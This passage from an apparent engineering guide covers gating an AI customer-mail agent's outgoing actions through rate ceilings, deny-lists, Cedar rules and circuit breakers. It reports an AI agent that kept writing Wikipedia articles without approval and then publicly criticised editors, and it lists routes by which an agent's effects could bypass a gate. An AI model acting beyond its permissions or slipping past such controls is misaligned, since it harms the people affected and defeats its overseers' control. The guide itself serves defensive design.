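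The sending service should look up the customer's address from the case number and ignore any address the model supplies. Under a similar rule in GitHub's specification, the job that publishes takes the destination from the project's settings or from the event that started the run, unless those settings explicitly let the agent choose. Looking up the address makes it harder for hostile text to redirect a letter, but it wouldn't have stopped the apologies to the archive, which all went to the right people.

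With a single sending service, all four workers share one token bucket. GitHub's limit per run would not be enough. If each case started a new run with a limit of one reply, the faulty database update would start thousands of runs, each within its limit.

The network boundary should let the workers reach only the model provider, the case records and the queue. The company should also cancel all other keys to the mail account and set a sending limit on the account if the mail provider offers one. That limit would still work if the sending service miscounted.

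The drawback is that when the sending service breaks down, no replies go out and customers wait longer for an answer. The workers still have no way to send letters unchecked.

### Finding routes that miss the gate

An inventory should start from effects, because a list of tools can hide duplicates. *Metis* (2026) notes that two tools can produce the same effect while passing through different checks. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) groups side effects into families, such as files, commands, network requests and software packages, and pairs them with tests for routes that avoid the gate. An operator can adapt that approach to an agent that sends and posts:

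- List every external effect the agent could cause, including messages, posts, tickets, payments and deletions. For each one, find all the tools that can produce it, including general-purpose tools such as a web browser or a command line.
- Find every copy of every credential that can produce those effects. Look in settings, files, logs, test systems and old servers, and cancel the copies nobody needs.
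- Check the programs the agent can start, including those that keep running after the tool call has ended.
- Check whether sub-agents, which are further agents that the first one starts, pass through the same gate and count towards the same ceiling. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* warns that one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more. That page gives a default limit of one for starting other workflows, while *Safe Outputs* gives three, so it is safer to set the number explicitly.
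- Find any scheduler or background service to which the agent can submit work. A scheduled job may run hours later under a different account, so check which credentials it will have then.
- Look for software that reacts to what the agent writes. If marking a case as closed triggers an automatic e-mail, the agent can send mail without using the mail tool. GitHub prevents one form of this by not letting posts from its automation account start further workflows.
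- Check whether tool servers can act on their own or send requests back to the harness, and whether those requests pass the gate.
- Try a harmless action that the gate must refuse on each route, using a test account. Confirm the refusal at the receiving end as well as in the gate's log.
- Record how many routes exist, how many pass the gate, how many can't cause an external effect and how many remain open. Close each open route or remove the credentials that make it useful before the agent goes live.

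## Setting rate ceilings

Once every letter has to go through one sending service, that service can count the letters and stop any above a limit. The protection this gives depends on what the service counts, how it counts and how low the operator sets the limit.

### The token bucket

A token bucket needs only two stored numbers, the permits left in the bucket and the time of the last request. When a letter arrives, the sending service takes these steps:

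1. It multiplies the minutes since the last request by r and adds that many permits to the bucket. If the total comes to more than B, it sets the bucket to B.
2. If the bucket holds at least one permit, it removes one and admits the letter.
3. Otherwise it refuses the letter and leaves the bucket as it is.

With B = 20 and r = 2 a minute, the system can send 20 letters at once after a quiet period, and then one every 30 seconds.

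The bound on unwanted letters during the stop time also applies to letters sent in any other period, so at most B + r × t letters can leave in t minutes. The customer-mail agent can therefore send up to 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 letters in an hour, 20 more than its rate of two a minute would give. To guarantee at most 120 with B still at 20, a company has to lower r to 100 an hour, or about 1.67 a minute.

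The guarantee fails if anything except the passing of time refills the bucket. In Microsoft's toolkit for controlling agents, as documented in *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a bucket starts full, and an agent gets a new full bucket whenever the operator changes its privilege level. If the sending service kept its bucket only in memory, each crash would give it 20 fresh permits. Ten crashes during a 31-minute stop time would raise the limit from 82 letters to 282. The service can avoid this by saving the two numbers to disk or by starting with an empty bucket. It should also use a clock that measures elapsed time, because correcting the date could otherwise fill the bucket at once.

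### Fixed and sliding windows

A simpler method is to count the letters sent in each clock hour and reset the count on the hour. Suppose the limit is 120 an hour and a fault begins 24 seconds before ten o'clock. The four workers can send 300 letters a minute, so they send 120 before the hour and another 120 in the first 24 seconds after it, which is twice the hourly limit in 48 seconds.

A sliding window removes this gap. The service records the time of each letter and sends a new one only if fewer than 120 were sent in the past 60 minutes. But all 120 can still be sent in the first 24 seconds, and customers then get no replies for most of an hour.

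Some systems save memory by estimating the sliding count from two hourly totals, assuming the previous hour's letters were evenly spread. If all 120 letters left at 9:59, the estimate at 10:30 would be 60, and the gate would admit 60 more. A mail agent sends too few letters for the memory savings to justify this error.

The table gives the most letters that can leave under each method when the workers send as fast as they can.

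| Method | Any 5 minutes | A 31-minute stop time | Any 60 minutes | Any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 per clock hour | 240 | 240 | 240 | 3,000 |
| 120 in any 60 minutes | 120 | 120 | 120 | 2,880 |
| Token bucket, B = 20 and r = 2 a minute | 30 | 82 | 140 | 2,900 |

The token bucket is the best of these against a sudden flood. A sliding window is simpler for a daily total and gives an exact limit. None of the settings in the table limits a whole day's mail to close to the normal 600 letters, so the company needs a separate daily limit.

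### One counter for all the workers

Giving each of the four workers its own bucket would quadruple the ceiling, and the ceiling would rise further on a hosting platform that starts extra workers when the queue gets long. If a database fault created thousands of tasks, the platform would start more workers, each with a full bucket.

Microsoft's limiter uses a lock to let several threads share a bucket safely. That type of lock works only within one running program, so four separate programs would still have four buckets.

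The company could divide the ceiling among the four workers, giving each a burst of five letters and one more every two minutes. The total would be right, but a worker with a rush of mail would have to refuse replies while the other three had unused permits.

The alternative is one counter that all the workers share. It has to check the bucket and remove the permit in one indivisible step, because otherwise two workers could both find one permit left and both send. Checking the counter over the network usually adds a few milliseconds per letter, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to write one.

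The more serious drawback is that the counter can break down. The gate must then either refuse every letter (fail closed) or admit them all (fail open). Failing open would remove the ceiling during an outage, when other software is also likely to misbehave. Failing closed makes sense for customer mail, since a late reply does less harm than thousands of wrong ones.

Workers can keep running through short outages by fetching permits in small batches, but the permits they hold add to the maximum burst. If each of four workers may hold two permits, they can have eight when a fault begins. Reducing the shared bucket from 20 permits to 12 keeps the maximum burst at 20.

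The customer-mail agent's single sending service avoids this problem until the company adds a second copy of the service for reliability.

### Choosing what to count

A single ceiling on all letters is too crude for the fault in the archive, because it counts every letter as equally harmful. Those apologies went to customers who had not written for months, whereas the agent's normal replies go to people who have just written. A separate ceiling of five a day on letters to people who have not written in the past 30 days would have cut the unwanted letters from 82 to five without stopping ordinary replies. The gate has to check when customers last wrote in the log of incoming mail, because the case database is the part that failed.

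This agent's ceiling can be zero for messages to people who have never written to it. An agent whose job includes contacting people first needs a low daily limit on those messages, counted separately from its replies.

The unit a ceiling counts has to reflect the possible harm, so a message copied to thirty addresses should use thirty permits. A public post has no fixed number of readers, so the operator has to count posts and keep the limit very low. For payments, the gate should limit the number as well as the value, since a fault that refunds one cent to each of 10,000 customers costs only $100 but will lead many of them to write in.

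Ceilings with different scopes limit different faults. A limit of three letters a day to any one customer would stop two automatic systems from answering each other all night, but it would not stop an agent from sending one apology to every person in an archive. An overall ceiling would limit that fault but would let the agent send 20 letters to the same person in a few seconds. A supplier that runs agents for several companies also needs a ceiling for each company, so that one company's fault does not use up the others' allowance.

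A letter should go out only if it is within every ceiling that applies. Microsoft's service-level limiter checks one bucket for the agent and another for the whole system, and refuses the request if either is empty. The gate should check all the buckets before it takes a permit from any. Otherwise, a letter that the overall ceiling blocks will still count against the customer's allowance.

The gate also has to identify the agent making each request. Microsoft's component for web requests reads the agent's name from a request header. An agent that could set this header itself would get a full bucket with every new name, so only the system-wide limit would constrain it. Tying the count to the agent's credentials prevents this.

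Agents that start other agents need a rule for dividing their allowance. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) require the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents to add up to no more than its own. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected use and returning a finished sub-agent's unused budget to a common pool. In their test with three agents and 50 research topics, no allocation broke the rule, as expected, because the software checks the sum before it hands out a budget.

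### Retries and slow loops

If the connection drops after a mail provider accepts a letter but before it confirms, the sending service cannot tell whether the letter went out, so it tries again. If the service counts only confirmed letters, a customer might get the same apology five times while the counter shows one. The service should therefore count each attempt against the ceiling before making it, and reverse the count only if the provider has clearly rejected the letter.

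*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for. Before each call to the model, a gateway calculates the most tokens the call could use, which is the full input plus the longest answer allowed. It reserves that amount, or refuses the call if the budget cannot cover it. After the call, it deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest. If it cannot establish what happened, it keeps the reservation in place. Retrying or restarting a step, or renaming the agent, does not create a new budget.

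Reserving first avoids the overshoot that Ye and Tan's system could not prevent because it could count a call's tokens only after the call ended. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens reached 56,000 before the monitor halted it. A gate for letters or payments can prevent overshoot more easily, because the request includes the number of recipients and the amount of money before anything is sent.

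A budget that never renews can also stop legitimate work, so Chen and colleagues set aside a fixed pool for recovering interrupted steps. All the retries in a run share this pool, and nothing refills it. Under three attacks designed to waste tokens, one model completed 55% to 64% of its tasks with the pool, compared with 21% to 31% without it. On ordinary tasks, the full system made little difference. One model completed 76% with or without it, and another completed 86% with it and 83% without. Under the heaviest attack of one type, however, the full system lowered task completion from 57% to 43%.

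A per-minute ceiling will miss a slow loop, even if the gate counts every retry. An agent that sends one unwanted letter a minute never reaches a ceiling of two a minute, and after a day it has sent 1,440. Ye and Tan give a second-hand account of two research agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until their owners received a bill for $47,000. On those figures, the loop cost about $3 a minute on average, so a ceiling of $5 a minute would never have stopped it, but a limit of $500 in any 24 hours would have done so in under three hours.

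Fixed delays between actions have the same weakness. When a GitHub agent workflow starts other workflows, it must wait five seconds between starts, and operators cannot turn the delay off. That delay alone would still permit 17,280 starts a day. The default maximum for each run keeps the number down.

A limit on each task can end a loop well before a daily total would. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With at most three rounds and a limit of 50,000 tokens, they used 90% fewer tokens than with six rounds and no token limit, but solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. The drop in problems solved was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems a real loss is quite possible. The limited agents also received running reports of their remaining budget, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ceiling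 from the effect of the reports.

### How low to set the ceiling

A ceiling set far above normal traffic gives no protection. The SEC found that the bank Merrill Lynch had set its hard limits on the size of share orders so high that they were ineffective. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the bank allowed a single order of up to 5 million shares for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, or about 63 times the daily volume. For some trading strategies the limit was as high as 25 million shares, which the bank cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

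The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, including a 99% fall in the share price of the software company Qualys. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the regulator's order, traces that fall to a customer's order for 381,020 shares that Merrill Lynch had entered with the wrong algorithm. A limit of 50,000 shares would have blocked it. Merrill Lynch had periodically reviewed its controls and confirmed that they worked as designed, but it never considered whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. The bank paid $12.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

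Default settings can mislead an operator in the same way. Microsoft's strictest default, intended for new and untrusted agents, is five requests a second with a burst of ten. That may suit database calls, but it allows 300 letters a minute, exactly as fast as the four workers send with no limit.

Exemptions can prevent a ceiling from limiting anyone. GitHub lets a project limit how often each user can start an agent workflow, but by default the limit does not apply to anyone with permission to change the project's code. An automated account with that permission would be exempt too.

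A ceiling that is too low can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, as *Persistent Billable State* shows for spending limits against denial-of-wallet attacks, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. The most expensive harmless session in its main measurements cost 2.5 cents, but on a separate set of 24 workflows, an agent with a fixed limit of ten cents completed only 13. It completed 22 under a policy that released more money when there was evidence of progress. Attackers can also exploit a low limit by using up the budget so that the agent cannot finish its task.

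For customer mail, a new incoming letter is good evidence of this kind because the agent cannot produce it. The company can let the agent send two letters for each one it receives, enough for a reply and perhaps a correction. A hostile sender could still trigger many replies by writing often, so the other ceilings have to stay in place.

The customer-mail agent's ceilings could then look like this:

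| What the sending service counts | Ceiling | Main fault it limits |
|---|---|---|
| All letters, one permit per recipient | Burst of 20, then 2 a minute | Sudden floods |
| All letters in any 24 hours | 900 | Slow loops and faults that start at night |
| Letters for each incoming letter | 2 | An agent that keeps returning to one case |
| Letters to one customer in any 24 hours | 3 | Automatic systems answering each other |
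| Letters to people who have not written for 30 days | 5 in any 24 hours | The apologies to the archive |
| Letters to people who have never written | 0 | Unsolicited mail |

The burst of 20 lets the agent answer a small backlog at once. The daily total of 900 is one and a half times a normal day's 600 letters. If a fault began at six in the evening and nobody noticed until eight the next morning, the token bucket alone, refilling at two letters a minute for 840 minutes, would let through 20 + 2 × 840 = 1,700 letters. The daily total would allow at most 900.

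These figures are starting points. Before using them, the company should test the proposed ceilings on a few months of past mail and count how many genuine replies each would have delayed. Because r equals the average rate in the busiest hour, a cluster of letters in that hour will sometimes empty the bucket. If this happens often, the company can raise B or r and recalculate the limit on unwanted letters.

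### What to do with the excess

A letter above the ceiling can wait in a queue, go to a person for approval, or be refused. Refusal is safest for the outside world, but the customer gets no answer unless the harness records the failure and someone deals with it. The agent may also retry immediately. Microsoft's component returns the number of seconds to wait and warns when the caller has used 80% of its allowance. The harness should act on both signals in code rather than rely on the model to slow down.

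Queuing suits short peaks, because ten genuine replies above the limit would clear in five minutes. In a serious fault, however, the queue would store unwanted letters and send them later. During a stop time of 31 minutes, the workers could write 9,300 letters, of which the sending service would release 82 and store 9,218. If somebody then stopped the agent but forgot the queue, the service would go on sending unwanted apologies at two a minute for more than three days, or longer if it reached the daily total and had to wait for the allowance to return. Genuine replies would be stuck behind them. The company should limit the queue to about 40 letters, a wait of 20 minutes, and have the service refuse any more and alert staff.

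Asking a person works only if the question is clear and rare. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes an error at Citigroup's London subsidiary, where a system constantly prompted its users. On 2 May 2022 a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the size showed minus 58 million, which looked about right.

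The order system had hard limits, which a trader could not override, and soft limits, which a trader could. It raised 711 warnings in one window that displayed 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the soundness of British banks, 65 of the warnings came from hard limits. The trader overrode all the others with one click, without scrolling down.

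One of the soft limits, set at $100 million for the total value of the basket, was well chosen. But because the data feed was down, its warning gave no amount and read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A final confirmation box showed the total, by then about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The hard limits applied only to individual stocks in the basket. They blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion from the basket of 349. The other 291 went on to the trading software. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on a basket's total value since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket.

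Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. European share prices dropped sharply during those minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The loss might have been far higher without a program that splits large orders into small ones and spreads them over the day. The program was meant to get a good average price, but here it worked as a rate ceiling. Automatic controls also suspended 242 of the orders during execution.

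Eleven days later Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London. That is still almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so a smaller error could get past it. The bank had also cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. It now returned the threshold to 5%.

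Neither the customer-mail agent nor the employee handling a case should be able to override the ceiling on the total. If staff need to exceed it, the gate should send a single approval request to someone with authority, stating the total: "The agent wants to send 4,200 letters; a normal day is 600." If the gate cannot calculate the total, it should block the letters. Any approved increase should expire after a fixed time.

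### Limits at the receiving service

Mail providers and other services often set their own limits. These are a useful second barrier, but providers choose them mainly to protect their own systems, and a limit that suits thousands of accounts may be far too high for one agent. The operator also has to prepare for an outside limit taking effect.

The PRA's notice gives an example from May 2018. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction without a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

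An agent could easily respond to a rejection in the same way. Splitting an action keeps each part within a limit on single actions but leaves the total unchanged, which is another reason to limit the total. When actions are linked, such as a refund and the message telling the customer about it, the gate should check that both are within their limits before it admits either. Citigroup later changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them, and a sending service can check its messages against the mail provider's limits in the same way.

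## Writing deny-lists that hold

A rate ceiling allows some messages to anyone, including a person who has asked the company never to write again. A deny-list can block even the first such message, but only if the message goes through the check and the check matches the recipient to an entry on the list. Matching is the harder part, because the same mailbox, website or person can be written in many ways.

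### What a list can contain

A deny-list entry can name a recipient, a domain (the part of an e-mail address after the @ sign), a type of action, an amount or a pattern in the content. The list for an agent that handles customer e-mail might block messages to one former customer or to any address at a newspaper, deletion of case records, refunds above $500 and text containing a payment-card number.

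Entries for action types are the most dependable, because the harness offers a fixed set of tools with fixed names. Content patterns are the least dependable, since a rule that blocks any 16 digits in a row will miss a card number with spaces in it and block a harmless 16-digit order number.

Rules about amounts often go wrong at the boundary. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services, gives a sample rule for the company's gateway, which checks agents' tool calls. The stated requirement is that one employee, John, may process refunds of $500 or less, but the rule allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is on the safe side, but one that allowed a forbidden refund would be just as easy to make.

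### How a match works

The gate handles each action in four steps:

1. It reduces the action to a standard form, with one spelling for each recipient, destination, tool and amount.
2. It compares the result with the entries on the list, which use the same form.
3. If an entry matches, it refuses the action and tells the harness so.
4. It logs the action, the matching entry and the time.

If the deny-list contains ben.ito@example.com but the case database has "Ben Ito, Ben.Ito@Example.COM", an exact comparison finds no match and the letter is sent. Before comparing addresses, the gate should remove the name and any spaces and convert capitals to lowercase. Some mail providers also deliver ben.ito+orders@example.com to Ben's mailbox. Ignoring the plus sign and everything between it and the @ would catch that form, but at another provider the address might belong to someone else, who would then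 get no reply. For a list of people who want no mail, wrongly blocking a message is usually less harmful than sending one to someone on the list.

A deny-list entry and the address checked against it need the same treatment, including how capitals are handled. Amazon's mail-sending service, SES, keeps a suppression list of addresses it will not deliver to. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon SES account-level suppression list*, the service ignores capitals when it sends, but the commands for managing the list need the exact capitals of the stored entry. An employee who looks up ben.ito@example.com could conclude that Ben is not on the list while SES is blocking mail to him because the entry is stored as Ben.Ito@example.com.

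The gate should compare domains by the whole parts between the dots, starting from the right. An entry for newspaper.example then covers mail.newspaper.example but not mynewspaper.example, which may be an unrelated site.

Even a standardised address identifies a mailbox rather than a person, and Ben may have a second one. The sending service already looks up each address from the case number, so it can also check the customer number against the deny-list and block letters to any address the company has for him.

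### Checking the final recipient

Standardizing the spelling of an address doesn't help when the address redirects to another site. A shortened link, for example, shows only the shortening service's domain. If the link redirects to a site on the deny-list, a gate that checks only the link as written will miss it.

When the agent fetches web pages, the gate can turn off automatic redirection and check each new address before it connects. Links inside a message are harder to check, because the owner of a short link can change its target after the message has been sent. The gate could follow the link first, but opening some links triggers an action, such as confirming a subscription. For customer mail, it is simpler to refuse every link that doesn't lead directly to the company's site.

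A mailing list can also hide a blocked recipient. An email to office@client.example may reach forty employees, one of whom has asked for no mail, although her address appears nowhere in the request. The company can check each member of its own mailing lists but usually can't see who is on anyone else's, so the gate should refuse outside addresses known to be mailing lists and require one recipient per email. An ordinary-looking address that forwards to several people will still get through.

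Sending each letter to only one recipient also avoids partial delivery. According to an AWS blog post, when a message has several recipients, SES delivers it to the valid addresses and returns an error for each suppressed one. A program that treats any error as a complete failure might send the letter again, and the valid recipients would get it twice.

After checking an address against the deny-list, the sending service should build the outgoing message from the standardized form it compared. If it forwards the original text instead, the mail provider may parse that text differently and deliver to an address the gate never checked.

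### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list blocks only what its author foresaw. Nobody at AI Village expected an agent to thank Rob Pike, so nobody could have put him on a deny-list in advance. An allow-list would have stopped the message, because it blocks every recipient who isn't listed.

An allow-list blocks some legitimate work. Suppose that 12 of the customer-mail agent's 600 daily replies should go to people whose addresses are not on record, such as a man writing on behalf of his mother. An allow-list of known customers blocks all 12. If an employee needs five minutes to check and add each address, staff spend an hour a day on this. A deny-list would block none of the 12, but it would also let the agent write to any stranger whose address came from hostile text.

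An allow-list works best when the company can briefly state what is legitimate, such as the few tools an agent needs or the people who have written to it. Computer commands also call for an allow-list, because people have repeatedly found ways around deny-lists of them. Dehghantanha advises several layers of defence because no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs. The best protection for an agent that only answers mail is to give it no command tool.

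A deny-list alone makes sense when legitimate destinations are too varied to list and one mistake does little harm, as when an agent can read public web pages but not write to them. For sending and posting, most operators need both an allow-list and a deny-list. The allow-list sets the general limits, and the deny-list removes particular cases within them. For example, an allow-list of known correspondents would permit a letter to a former customer who has opted out of all mail, so only the deny-list can stop it.

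### Any prohibition beats any permission

When an action matches both the allow-list and the deny-list, the gate needs a fixed rule for resolving the conflict. The safe rule is to refuse the action if any prohibition matches, however many permissions also match. Some systems apply the first matching rule instead, so an employee who adds a permission above an old prohibition cancels the prohibition without noticing.

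Cedar, a language for writing access rules, builds in the safer order. In an example from *Cedar* (2024), the paper describing its design, one rule lets users create task lists and another forbids interns to do so. When an intern named Aaron tries to create one, both rules match and the system refuses. For the mail agent, two such rules might be:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"customer-mail",
        action == Action::"sendLetter", resource)
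when { context.hasWrittenBefore };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendLetter", resource)
when { context.optedOut };
```

The "principal" is whoever is acting, and the "context" holds facts that the gate supplies with each request. The permit rule lets this agent write to anyone who has written before, and the forbid rule stops every sender from writing to anyone who has opted out. If neither rule matches, Cedar refuses the letter, so a set of permit rules works as an allow-list. The order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS says it has proved these properties with automated reasoning, which checks them mathematically rather than by trying examples.

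The proof covers how Cedar combines the rules, but not whether the gate supplies the right facts. If the opt-out database is down and the gate leaves out "optedOut", the forbid rule produces an error. According to its documentation, Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. The permit rule still matches, so the letter goes out to someone who may have opted out.

Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because otherwise an error in one new rule, added to a hundred working ones, could suddenly block every request. That concern is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but for outgoing mail a short stoppage usually does less harm. Cedar reports errors along with each decision, so the sending service can refuse any letter whose evaluation produced one. The condition can also go in the permit rule, as it does in AWS's refund limit. If the amount is missing, Cedar skips that rule and refuses the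 refund because nothing permits it.

A forbid rule can include an "unless" clause. For example, it can block letters to people who have opted out of advertising unless they have just asked a question. The clause lifts only that prohibition, so another rule must still permit the letter.

An operator can't tell from the policy language alone whether a prohibition overrides a permission. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service that reads Cedar conditions but makes this priority configurable. Testing a request that matches one permission and one prohibition will show which takes precedence in a given system.

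Cedar's response also lists the rules that decided the result, and these belong in the log. A refusal with no rules listed means that no permission matched, and the company may need to widen its allow-list. If the response lists a prohibition, the deny-list either worked as intended or contains a mistake.

### Suppression lists and opt-out duties

Mail providers have long used deny-lists. SES, for example, adds an address to a customer's list when a message fails permanently or, with the usual settings, when the recipient reports it as spam. It then accepts further messages to that address but does not send them. This protects the recipient, but the agent's harness may record an undelivered message as sent. SES also leaves these messages out of the account's rates of failed mail and complaints, so a circuit breaker that relies on those rates will not trip when an agent keeps writing to addresses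 on the list. The company's own gate should therefore check the list first and return a clear refusal.

The provider's list also has gaps. Gmail doesn't pass complaints to SES, so a Gmail user who marks an email as spam isn't added to the list. An operator can set up a group of sending options that turns off all suppression, including the account's list, for mail sent with it.

In the United States, the law requires some deny-list entries. The CAN-SPAM Act gives recipients the right to stop a company's commercial e-mail. According to the FTC, the consumer-protection agency that enforces the act, a company must honour an opt-out within 10 business days, and its opt-out method must keep working for at least 30 days after each message. The company may not require recipients to do more than reply by e-mail or visit a single web page. It remains responsible when it hires another firm to send the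 mail, so it presumably would also be responsible for an agent bought from a supplier.

Each unlawful e-mail can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. In the faulty archive example, 120 of the 6,000 apologies were addressed to people on the deny-list. If those 120 e-mails had been advertisements to people who had opted out, and no gate had stopped them, the maximum penalties would have been about $6.4 million.

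Real apologies and answers to customers' questions are mostly exempt, because the act covers messages whose main purpose is commercial. But a model's choice of wording can change the category. The FTC compares two e-mails with the subject line "Your Account Statement". One starts with shipment details and ends with a line about new products, and is probably exempt. The other starts with special offers and mentions the order only at the end, and is probably commercial. An agent that opens its reply with a product recommendation could therefore turn an exempt message into an advertisement. A content pattern won't catch this reliably, so it is safer to apply advertising opt-outs to everything except answers to a customer's new message, and to have staff read a sample of those answers.

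### Pages that exclude bots

Editors of a Wikipedia page can exclude bots (automated editing programs) by placing a marker called "Bots" in the page's text. A bot that reads the marker before each edit always has the current exclusion, with no separate copy to keep up to date. The English Wikipedia's bot policy lists checking for the marker among features that operators "may wish to implement", so the marker is a voluntary convention. The policy does require approval for each task before a bot starts, and administrators can block accounts that run without it.

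In March 2026 a Wikipedia administrator blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had written articles without approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent had interpreted the rules as allowing it to continue. Wikipedia could enforce the block because it controls the accounts on its site, but it had no control over the agent's GitHub blog, where the agent then criticised the editors. An operator who wants to prevent public complaints therefore has to deny that type of action at every destination, since a deny-list naming only Wikipedia would have missed the blog.

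Site owners can't assume that visiting agents will respect their limits. Holt reports that the organisation behind Wikipedia has linked OpenAI's agents to an outage and unauthorized activity (*Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, 2026). An operator who wants an agent to respect a site's exclusions should have the gate read the exclusion marker and refuse the edit, because the model may overlook the marker.

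### Keeping the list current

A deny-list needs a named person who is responsible for its accuracy and decides disputed entries. Practical Law, a legal reference service, recommends recording opt-outs in one central database, noting whether each covers all of the company's mail, one programme such as a newsletter, or one brand. Without that record, staff can't tell whether a person who unsubscribed from the newsletter still wants answers about an order.

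New entries should take effect within seconds. The law allows 10 business days, which suits a monthly newsletter, but the mail agent sends about 6,000 letters in that time. The sending service should check the central list as it releases each letter, because the letter may have waited 20 minutes in the queue and the customer may have opted out in the meantime.

Many customers will opt out by replying "please stop writing to me", and the agent may be the first to process that reply. It can be allowed to request a deny-list entry, but only for the address the reply came from. Otherwise hostile text could make it block mail to other customers. The agent should not be able to remove entries.

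How long an entry should last depends on why it was added. An opt-out should stay until the person withdraws it. A temporary block, such as one on a client whose automatic replies are out of control, needs an end date, or it will keep blocking mail after people have forgotten the cause. Entries for dead addresses fall between these two cases, because a mailbox may start working again. Amazon's shared list, which covers addresses that recently failed for any SES customer, keeps an entry for up to 14 days, according to AWS's *Understanding email deliverability in Amazon SES*. Entries on a customer's own list stay until someone removes them, and AWS advises against automating the removal. Staff should first check why the address is there.

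Extra copies of a list soon become outdated. The SES account list applies in only one AWS region, so a backup sending service in another region would start with a different list. AWS's *Using tenant-level suppression lists in Amazon SES* explains that a supplier sending for several companies can give each its own list, so that a complaint about one company doesn't block the others. SES then uses that list instead of the account's, so the supplier has to copy over any older entries that should still apply.

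SES also deletes an account's suppression list if the account's sending is paused for more than 90 days, as can happen after an incident. A company that then resumed sending would email everyone who had complained, unless it had kept the master copy in its own database.

### A list for the customer-mail agent

The sending service could apply these rules alongside the ceilings:

| What the gate checks | What it refuses |
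|---|---|
| Type of action | Anything except sending a letter |
| Recipient's history | Anyone who has never written to the company |
| Opt-outs from all mail | Every letter to that customer number or any of its addresses |
| Opt-outs from advertising | Every letter, unless the log of incoming mail shows an unanswered one from that customer |
| Domain | Newspapers, courts and regulators, whose letters go to staff |
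| Number of recipients | More than one, or a known mailing list |
| Links | Any link that doesn't lead directly to the company's site |
| Content | Payment-card numbers, with or without spaces |

The first two rules and the one on links are allow-lists, since each refuses everything outside a permitted set.

Six test messages show how the rules work together:

| Message | Result | Is the result right? |
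|---|---|---|
| A reply to a customer who wrote this morning | Admitted | Yes |
| An apology to Ben.Ito@Example.COM, when the list of opt-outs from all mail has the address in small letters | Refused | Yes |
| A reply with a shortened link to a repair guide | Refused | Yes, though the guide may be harmless |
| A reply to a customer, copied to her office's mailing list | Refused | Yes, and the agent can write to her alone |
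| A reply to a customer who once opted out of all mail but wrote today about a faulty heater | Refused | No, because she wants an answer |
| A promise of a refund the company doesn't offer, to a customer who wrote today | Admitted | No |

When every prohibition takes precedence, the gate refuses even the reply about the heater. An exception for new letters, like the exception for advertising, would allow that reply, but it would also let the agent write again to someone whose new letter says only "I told you to stop". A heater fault may be urgent, so the gate should alert an employee as soon as it refuses the reply.

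No deny-list entry matches the false promise. The company could block every letter containing the word "refund", but that would also stop correct answers to a common question, and the agent could still promise to "return your money".

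## Building a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker can stop a fault that stays under every rate ceiling and matches no deny-list entry, if the fault changes something the breaker measures. The operator has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, and how sending resumes after a trip.

### The three states

The states take their names from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. A closed breaker lets actions through, an open one blocks them, and a half-open one lets a few through as a test. In the table, a bounce is the error report that comes back from an address that doesn't work.

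| State | What passes | Next state in ordinary software | Next state for the customer-mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Every action the other controls admit | Open, when failures reach a threshold | Open, when any chosen signal reaches its threshold or an employee trips the breaker |
| Open | Nothing | Half-open, when a timer runs out | Half-open, when an authorised employee has found and fixed the cause |
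| Half-open | A few trial actions | Closed if the trial succeeds, open if it fails | Closed after 20 trial letters without a bounce, open after the first bounce |

The timer suits a breaker that guards a remote service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the wait gives the failing system time to recover. In the sample code in *Circuit Breaker*, one successful call after the wait closes the breaker.

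An agent's breaker should stay open until a person has dealt with the cause. Waiting doesn't repair a database that has marked thousands of closed cases as open. Suppose the mail agent's breaker allowed a single trial letter after ten minutes. Four in five addresses in the archive still work, so the letter would probably arrive. If it did, the breaker would close, and the agent would send about 25 more apologies before the breaker tripped again.

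Like the token bucket's count, the breaker's state has to survive a restart. The same sample code starts every new breaker in the closed state, so an employee who restarted the service while looking for the fault would let it resume sending the apologies. If the sending service can't read the saved state, it should start with the breaker open.

### Choosing what to measure

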